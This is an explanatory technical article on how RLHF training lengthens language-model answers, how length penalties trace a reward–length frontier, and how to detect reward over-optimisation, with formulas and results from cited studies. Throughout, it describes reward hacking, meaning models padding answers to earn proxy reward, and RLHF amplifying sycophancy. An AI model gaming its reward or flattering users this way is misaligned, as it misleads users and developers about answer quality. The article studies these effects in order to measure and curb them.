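# Trading reward against length when training language models, and detecting reward over-optimisation

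## Background: training on a reward, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This makes the model fluent but does not make it useful to someone with a question, so developers add a shorter phase. In this phase, the model answers prompts, an automatic procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that receive high rewards more likely.

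Training on a reward often makes answers longer, and the extra text is sometimes useful to the reader and sometimes padding. To limit this, developers subtract a length penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the number of tokens. A heavier penalty tends to produce a model with shorter answers and a lower reward, so models trained with different penalties show the trade-off between reward and length.

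### Demonstrations and comparisons

Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

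The contractors next ranked answers that the models had written, between four and nine for each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests:

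P(a person prefers y_w to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, and r(x, y) the score the reward model gives response y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all the pairs. This term is large for a pair when the reward model scores the loser well above the winner.

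Only differences between scores enter that formula, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and Ouyang et al. had to set the zero point by hand. The score is also only a prediction of what people will pick, and it is often wrong. Ouyang et al.'s reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose choices they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. That is roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

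### Raising the reward

From here on the language model in training is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF adjusts it to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is π. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training started from, usually the supervised one. E[ ] is an average over training prompts x and over responses y that the policy writes to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference counts as log 10, or about 2.3, in the average. The number β sets how heavily this divergence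 is penalised, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that response's reward.

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL term to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A reward model is trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from that range. Like a length penalty, the KL term multiplies a weight by a quantity the developer wants to reduce.

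Training increases this objective through the policy gradient, a kind of trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward procedure scores them, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get each response's advantage. Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the simplest versions, every token in a response gets the same credit, so if a correct answer includes three needless paragraphs, those paragraphs become more likely too.

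Developers want to make several updates from each batch of responses because generating responses takes a lot of compute, but doing so without safeguards can ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to prevent this. PPO divides the probability of each token (in general, each action) after the update by its probability before, and removes any incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

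PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method that does without one, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

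A_i is the advantage of response i and r_i is its reward. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem, one of them correct, have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt. Groups in real training are larger, with 64 responses each in *DeepSeekMath*. Dropping the value model roughly halves the memory and computing needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models that it merged into DeepSeek-V4.

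### Learned and checkable rewards

PPO and GRPO can use a reward from any source. For example, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the model's code against tests. Many papers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking in large-scale training. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and added a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. It didn't use learned reward models in this part of the training because it had found them open to reward hacking in long runs. It used them for general requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, because a program can't check the quality of the answers. It limited their use to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it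 had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

Some rewards sit between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria that add or subtract points. A second language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total, so the calculation is fixed but depends on judgments that can be wrong.

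A checkable reward based only on the final answer scores a lucky guess with invented reasoning as highly as a sound derivation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward can also be too strict. *Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for training a model of under a billion parameters to answer open questions. The strictest, given only for an exact match with the reference answer, produced the worst results, even when results were measured by exact matches. Partial credit for overlapping words did better.

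Still, developers seem to trust checkable rewards more, and the weight on the KL term, β, roughly indicates how much. *DeepSeekMath*, which used a learned reward model, set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which loosens the constraint further.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One response is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Another praises the question, explains what heat does to protein, lists tips on choosing a saucepan and recommends "six to ten minutes, depending on taste", although ten minutes gives a hard yolk. Suppose also that the reward model scores the first response 1.1 and the second 1.8, because thorough answers usually won in the comparisons it was trained on. By the Bradley–Terry formula,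 that gap of 0.7 predicts that two in three people would prefer the second. Someone who wants a runny yolk should prefer the first, but training will make the second style more common on this prompt and probably on others like it.

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality nobody can measure on every response. To find out whether that quality is improving, researchers need a gold score, a measure kept out of training, such as human ratings or a stronger reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked both scores and found that the gold score first rose with the proxy, then fell while the proxy kept rising. Over-optimisation is this later phase, when true quality falls as the proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues present it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once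 people aim at it.

Maximising an imperfect reward can greatly improve a model's answers before it starts to make them worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the reward itself is flawed. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model can therefore miss the problem entirely, so detecting it requires a different measure. For example, in one of DeepSeek's runs with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive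 programming problems, fell.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, without showing the intended quality. The saucepan tips are a mild case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (one point) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (no points), although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

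Whether proxies of that sort are safe depends on which policies are allowed. The robot either cleans a room or does not, whereas a language model chooses its responses by probability. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such probabilistic policies are allowed, a proxy is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The proof shows that bad policies are possible, but not that training will find them, or find them soon.

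*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking has occurred only if the true reward ends up below that of a chosen base policy. In its example, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still, and the result is worse than ordinary human driving. A language model whose true reward has peaked and then fallen, but is still higher than at the start of training, has over-optimised. Under this definition, it has not hacked its reward if the starting model is the base policy. In the looser sense of exploiting a flaw, a model can hack its reward while its answers improve overall, by padding them and also getting more of them right, so a rising gold score does not rule out padding.

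### Score against length

Suppose a developer trains four models that differ only in the strength of the length penalty and tests them on the same prompts.

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 60 |
| B | 250 | 70 |
| C | 300 | 66 |
| D | 500 | 74 |

B has a higher score and shorter answers than C, so someone who cares only about score and length has no reason to pick C. No model beats A, B or D on both measures. A gives the shortest answers, D has the highest score, and B outscores A, the only model with shorter answers than B's. A, B and D form the frontier, the best score reached at each average length, which economists call a Pareto front.

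A frontier does not determine which of its members to choose. D scores four points more than B but uses 250 more tokens, and whether the gain is worth the extra length depends on the reader's patience and the cost of computing. It also depends on what the score measures. Suppose the scores in the table are proxy rewards, and human raters would agree with all of them except D's, which they would put at 65. Then B beats D as well, and the frontier loses its longest member.

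Longer responses can still be worthwhile, so growing length alone does not prove reward hacking or justify stopping a run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was trained only on checkable rewards for correctness and format, neither of which directly rewarded length. Its responses still grew steadily longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both accuracy and length jumped. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

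Rising accuracy also doesn't prove that every extra token helped. Part of the growth in response length in a run like this can come from the training algorithm, because standard GRPO has a bias that can favour longer responses (*OR Else*, 2026).

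## Why training makes answers longer

The bias in GRPO is one of several reasons why answers grow. In RLHF, the growth usually starts because the raters who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones. The reward model amplifies this preference, and training then pushes the policy towards lengths the raters may never have wanted.

### What raters prefer

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models, on a scale of 1 to 100. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for the same increase in relevance to the prompt. Raters also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. Some probably were, so the correlation alone doesn't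 show that raters were mistaken.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test. They had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between pairs of answers. The better answer was almost always longer. The team then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers who had judged the original pairs made 300 new choices. The share who chose the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the longer answer equally in both rounds, it accounts for about two-thirds of the better answers' original 20.3-point margin above 50%. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length, since the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

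### From comparisons to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length throughout RLHF, using three datasets of comparisons. WebGPT has questions with answers ranked by people. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote both a deliberately good and a deliberately bad reply. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

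| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's reward model had the strongest preference for length, even though its raters had the weakest. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model separated the winner from the loser in its training pairs. Confidence was close to zero for most pairs. Where it was high, the reward model mostly scored the longer answer higher, even in pairs where the shorter one had won. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it when it can't learn what else made an answer better.

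The last column of the table comes from sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measuring how much PPO raised the reward within each bucket. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so nearly all of the gain came from moving to longer answers. Stack's answers were already near the length limit before PPO, which may be why more of its gain came from something other than length. These estimates are rough because, on WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. Repeating the analysis with three times the KL weight, to get more overlap, gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%.

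Next, the team replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward peaked at a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT) and fell on either side of it. A panel of OpenAI models standing in for human raters compared the new answers with those of the starting model. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO, with a learned reward model, won 58%, 58% and 63%.

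The panel probably preferred longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also tried picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model. These answers were longer than the length-only policy's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. The team suspects the KL term made the difference. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the starting model, so lengthening an answer with description may incur a smaller KL penalty than lengthening it with filler. Without the KL term, the length-only policy on RLCD wrote 163 tokens instead of 98, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

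### What reduced the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO: a heavier KL term, a length penalty, leaving long answers out of the updates, and rescaling the reward. On WebGPT, all except the length penalty cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, with win rates of 45% to 49% against ordinary PPO. The length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, with a win rate of 44%. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model and a lower reward than ordinary PPO.

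Changing the reward model had larger but less consistent effects. One method removed comparisons from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and they beat ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

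Another method added training pairs that ranked an answer to the question above a good answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length without making the reward model less accurate. The resulting policy's answers averaged 139 tokens and roughly tied with those from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, however, the answers became longer and won less often. A third method, training the reward model only on pairs that had been difficult for it, mostly made it less accurate.

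The team concluded that the reward model was the main source of the growth. To support this, they also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to favour shorter answers, and PPO with that reward did not make answers longer. The policies and most of the reward models were small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer systems.

### When length deserves credit

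A length penalty often subtracts the same amount for every token, which assumes that the reward model's bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this assumption by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200. Beyond that, they found no clear relation. On data like theirs, the total penalty would therefore keep growing after the bias had levelled off.

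They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the fitted curve. The original 7-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 80% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 59% of the time when the shorter one had. After the correction, the figures were 71% and 67%. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% because longer answers won more often in the test data. When they used the corrected model to choose the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 146 tokens instead of 170 and won more often in a comparison that adjusted for length.

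Zhao and colleagues doubt that length and preference should be uncorrelated, since people sometimes ask for detail. Chen and colleagues found that about 24% of their participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% for a shorter one. Their automatic search missed many indirect requests, so both figures are probably too low. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

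Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that uses the prompt to decide how much length should count. A request to explain something to a five-year-old may call for a long answer, while asking what makes garlic spicy may not. They tested the model on WebGPT against an ordinary reward model and one trained on length-balanced data, and split the test pairs by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

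| Reward model | Errors where length seemed to matter | Errors elsewhere | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Length-balanced | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Balancing removed one kind of error but added another. The prompt-dependent model did only one point better overall, and the split is crude because a longer answer can win for reasons unrelated to its length. The policies differed more clearly. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, and it won 37% of their comparisons and lost 28%. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and dataset showed no length hacking.

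Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. Penalising length during policy training can also create another problem. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), it made the policy overconfident.

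### Direct preference optimisation

Answers also grow when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without generating new responses. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with the score r(x, y) replaced by β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], which researchers call the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference model.

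Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In their summarisation data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained policies still wrote answers about twice as long on average. In one dialogue run, most of this growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length kept rising. Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

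Park and colleagues traced the growth in length to responses unlike those in the dataset. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers written by the trained policy. The dataset's comparisons contain few very long answers, so they do little to stop the implicit reward from rising with length among such answers. This is only a partial explanation, because the implicit reward is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. A policy that has shifted towards long answers will tend to give them a high implicit reward, whatever caused the shift.

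The loss function may also contribute. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is inherently sensitive to length in this way. Its modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10–40% and performed better.

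### Dividing by length

With checkable rewards, the GRPO bias mentioned earlier lengthens wrong answers in particular. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the cause in a single division. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token's share of the advantage is

A_i / (number of tokens in response i)

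In the earlier group of four answers with one correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which is divided equally among its tokens. Each token's share is −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore pushes down each token of the short wrong answer ten times as hard, and over many updates the remaining wrong answers tend to be long. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger share of the positive advantage.

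Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response. With a constant of 1,000 and the same advantage, each token's share is −0.00058 in both wrong answers. The total penalty is then ten times as large for the long answer as for the short one, whereas standard GRPO makes the two totals equal.

They compared the methods on mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so dividing by length doesn't explain all of the growth. After the reward began rising more slowly, answers kept growing under standard GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers to test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy. However, it also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The problem is older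 than GRPO. The team found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

The effect of the division varies between runs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them, and that in GRPO the two effects roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with the probabilities of whole responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. A small test on school mathematics problems in *R²PO* (2026) found a slight change in the predicted direction. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

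### Information and padding

Singhal and colleagues' sample answers illustrate what the extra text contains. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences that mentioned medical conditions and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Another question was which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for several sentences.

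*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorted the text of model answers by its function. About 18% was irrelevant and 5% was conversational filler. Another 21% was additional information and 11.5% was explanation, both of which a reader may or may not want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly divides answer quality into the amount of information, which depends on length, and properties unrelated to length, such as trustworthiness.

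*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether language models that act as judges can distinguish padding from added content. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. In 25 more, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the judges leaned towards the padded answers, but chose the complete answer over the shortened one 88–100% of the time. The second result alone doesn't show that a judge recognises completeness, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs.

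## How changing the penalty weight traces a frontier

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount, the penalty weight α, from the reward for every token, whether the token adds information or padding. Extra text therefore tends to remain after training only if it raises the reward by more than α per token. Developers often run a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in α or a few other settings. Under ideal conditions, the resulting models lie on a frontier between reward and length.

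### Four possible answers

Suppose a policy can give only four responses to a prompt, and training has no KL term.

| Length (tokens) | Proxy reward | True quality | Proxy gain over the next shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Training then favours the response with the highest proxy reward after the penalty. If α is 0.5 per 100 tokens, the totals for the 100-, 200-, 300- and 400-token responses are 0.5, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, so the 300-token response scores highest. Going from 300 to 400 tokens adds 0.4 to the proxy reward, so the 400-token response scores highest only when α is below 0.4. By the same comparison, the best length is 300 tokens for α between 0.4 and 0.6, 200 tokens between 0.6 and 1.0, and 100 tokens above 1.0.

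With no penalty, the policy gives the 400-token response, which has a proxy reward 0.4 higher than the 300-token one but a true quality 0.5 lower. Any α between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids this loss, but an α above 1.0 is worse than no penalty, because the policy then gives a response with a true quality of 1.0 instead of 1.6. The proxy rewards alone don't show which weight is best, because they rise with each increase in length.

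In this example, each extra 100 tokens adds less to the proxy reward than the last. If one step added more than the step before it, no penalty weight would give the response between them the highest score. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) describes this limitation of weighted sums.

### The best policy at each weight

A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of responses, and RLHF usually includes the KL term. With L(y) as the number of tokens in response y, the objective becomes

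maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − α · E[ L(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*ODIN* (2024) used this penalty, with a constant α, in PPO runs. Suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. The solution for a given α is then

π_α(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − αL(y)) / β ) / Z_α(x)

where Z_α(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, fix a prompt and rearrange this definition:

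r − αL = β log Z_α + β log( π_α / π_ref )

Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z_α − β · KL(π ‖ π_α)

The first term does not depend on the policy π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest only at π = π_α. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for a general reward, so it also covers r − αL.

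Suppose two responses have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model, but one is 100 tokens longer. With α = 0.001 per token and β = 0.1, the policy gives the longer one exp(−1), or about 37%, of the shorter one's probability.

### How length and reward change

Raising α slightly makes responses shorter than the policy's average more likely and longer ones less likely. For any property g of a response that has a numerical value, differentiating the formula for π_α gives, for one prompt,

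dE[g]/dα = −Cov(g, L) / β

Cov(g, L) is the covariance between g and length across the policy's own responses. It is positive if longer responses tend to have higher values of g and negative if they tend to have lower ones. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule with a general score in place of length. Setting g to length itself turns the covariance into a variance:

dE[L]/dα = −Var(L) / β

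A variance is never negative, so at the ideal optimum a heavier penalty never makes answers longer. It shortens them fastest on prompts where the policy's responses vary most in length.

The trade-off with reward has an equally simple form. Let F be the reward after subtracting the KL term, E[r] − β · KL. The highest value of the full objective is then F − αE[L]. If α rises by a tiny amount, this value falls by E[L] times that amount. The accompanying shift in the policy makes no further difference to first order, because the policy was already at the maximum. It follows that

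dF / dE[L] = α

When F is plotted against average length, the slope of the curve at each model equals the penalty weight α used to train it. For a model trained with α = 0.002 per token, moving along the frontier to answers ten tokens longer would raise F by about 0.02. Models with longer answers have smaller penalty weights, so the curve flattens to the right and is level at α = 0. The first small cuts in length from an unpenalised policy therefore barely reduce F.

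Each model in such a sweep is on the frontier. If another policy had a higher F without longer answers on average, it would have scored higher on the objective, so training would have found it instead. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses this argument for weighted sums in general.

Researchers often plot raw reward, without the KL term, against length. The slope of that curve is Cov(r, L)/Var(L), which generally differs from the penalty weight α. A sweep at a fixed KL weight β also may not reach the highest raw reward at each length, since a policy further from the reference might do better.

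### When quality peaks before the proxy

Now let g be the true quality of a response. Dividing its rate of change by that of length cancels β and leaves

dE[g] / dE[L] = Cov(g, L) / Var(L)

For a set of prompts, the covariance and the variance are each computed within a prompt and then averaged over prompts. This matters because hard questions may get long answers that are often wrong, while easy ones get short answers that are usually right. Length and quality would then be negatively correlated across the whole set, even if longer answers to any given question were better.

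As α falls and answers lengthen, average quality rises while the averaged covariance is positive, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. At that point, longer responses are on average no better than shorter responses to the same prompt. The proxy can still be rising. If the proxy equals true quality plus an error e, its slope is

Cov(g, L)/Var(L) + Cov(e, L)/Var(L)

At the quality peak, the first term is zero, so any further gain in proxy reward comes entirely from the reward model overrating longer answers.

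The four responses from the earlier example illustrate this once we restore the KL term. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 25%, and β is 0.2.

| α per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 160 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 206 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 264 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.4 | 325 | 2.66 | 1.87 |
| 0.2 | 367 | 2.86 | 1.74 |
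| 0 | 387 | 2.95 | 1.66 |

The policy now mixes all four responses, so its average length changes smoothly instead of jumping. Quality peaks at about 270 tokens, with α near 0.58, while the proxy keeps rising up to 387 tokens. At α = 0.6, the standard deviation of length is about 80 tokens, so by the variance formula, raising α by 0.1 should shorten answers by about 32 tokens, which is close to the exact figure of 31.

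These results describe an ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the objective is concave when the policy can be any distribution, so there are no inferior peaks to get stuck on. This guarantee is lost for a neural network, because its policy depends on its parameters in a complicated way. Runs also stop early or fail, as Singhal and colleagues' length-penalised runs did on two of their three datasets. A real sweep can therefore produce models below the frontier, or even longer answers at a heavier penalty.

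There is some evidence that the covariance also predicts whether training increases or reduces another side effect, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that KL-regularised training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

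Next, the team picked the highest-scoring of N responses from an ordinary chat model. A larger N made the chosen response agree more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the prediction about direction, although it tests selection among responses rather than a training sweep. Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction can reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because a few responses with extremely high rewards come to dominate. A covariance measured at the start of a sweep may therefore not hold throughout.

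### Several penalties

Developers may want to limit other things besides length, such as sycophancy or unsafe content. With costs c_1, c_2 and so on, each with its own weight, the reward becomes

r − α_1c_1 − α_2c_2 − …

The best policy has the same exponential form, with this sum in place of r − αL. Li and colleagues give the formula for any number of rewards and constraints. Changing one weight now affects every cost:

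dE[c_j]/dα_k = −Cov(c_j, c_k) / β

A heavier length penalty also reduces sycophancy if long answers tend to be sycophantic, and it increases overconfidence if short answers tend to be overconfident. The increase in overconfidence would fit what Lamparth and colleagues saw. These effects are symmetrical because the covariance of two costs doesn't depend on their order. With several costs, the frontier becomes a surface, and each weight is its slope in the direction of that weight's cost, with the other average costs held fixed.

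A penalty weight can also be derived from a limit on the penalised behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derived the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model. It is the RLHF policy for the reward r − λA, where A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight just large enough to satisfy the limit. For a single prompt, if every agreeing response had a reward of 1.5 and every correcting one 1.0, λ would be 0.5. They did not test this correction in training.

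### Averaging trained models

The number of training runs grows quickly when sweeping several weights. Trying five values for each of three penalties takes 125 runs, one for each combination. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two approaches that need less compute: training one policy per objective and combining them, or training a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

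Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, took the first approach. They trained one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged the policies' parameters, the numbers that make up a neural network. If θ_1 and θ_2 are the parameters of two policies, then

(1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2

is a new policy for each λ between 0 and 1. Two training runs thus produce a whole curve, and choosing a point on it requires only testing.

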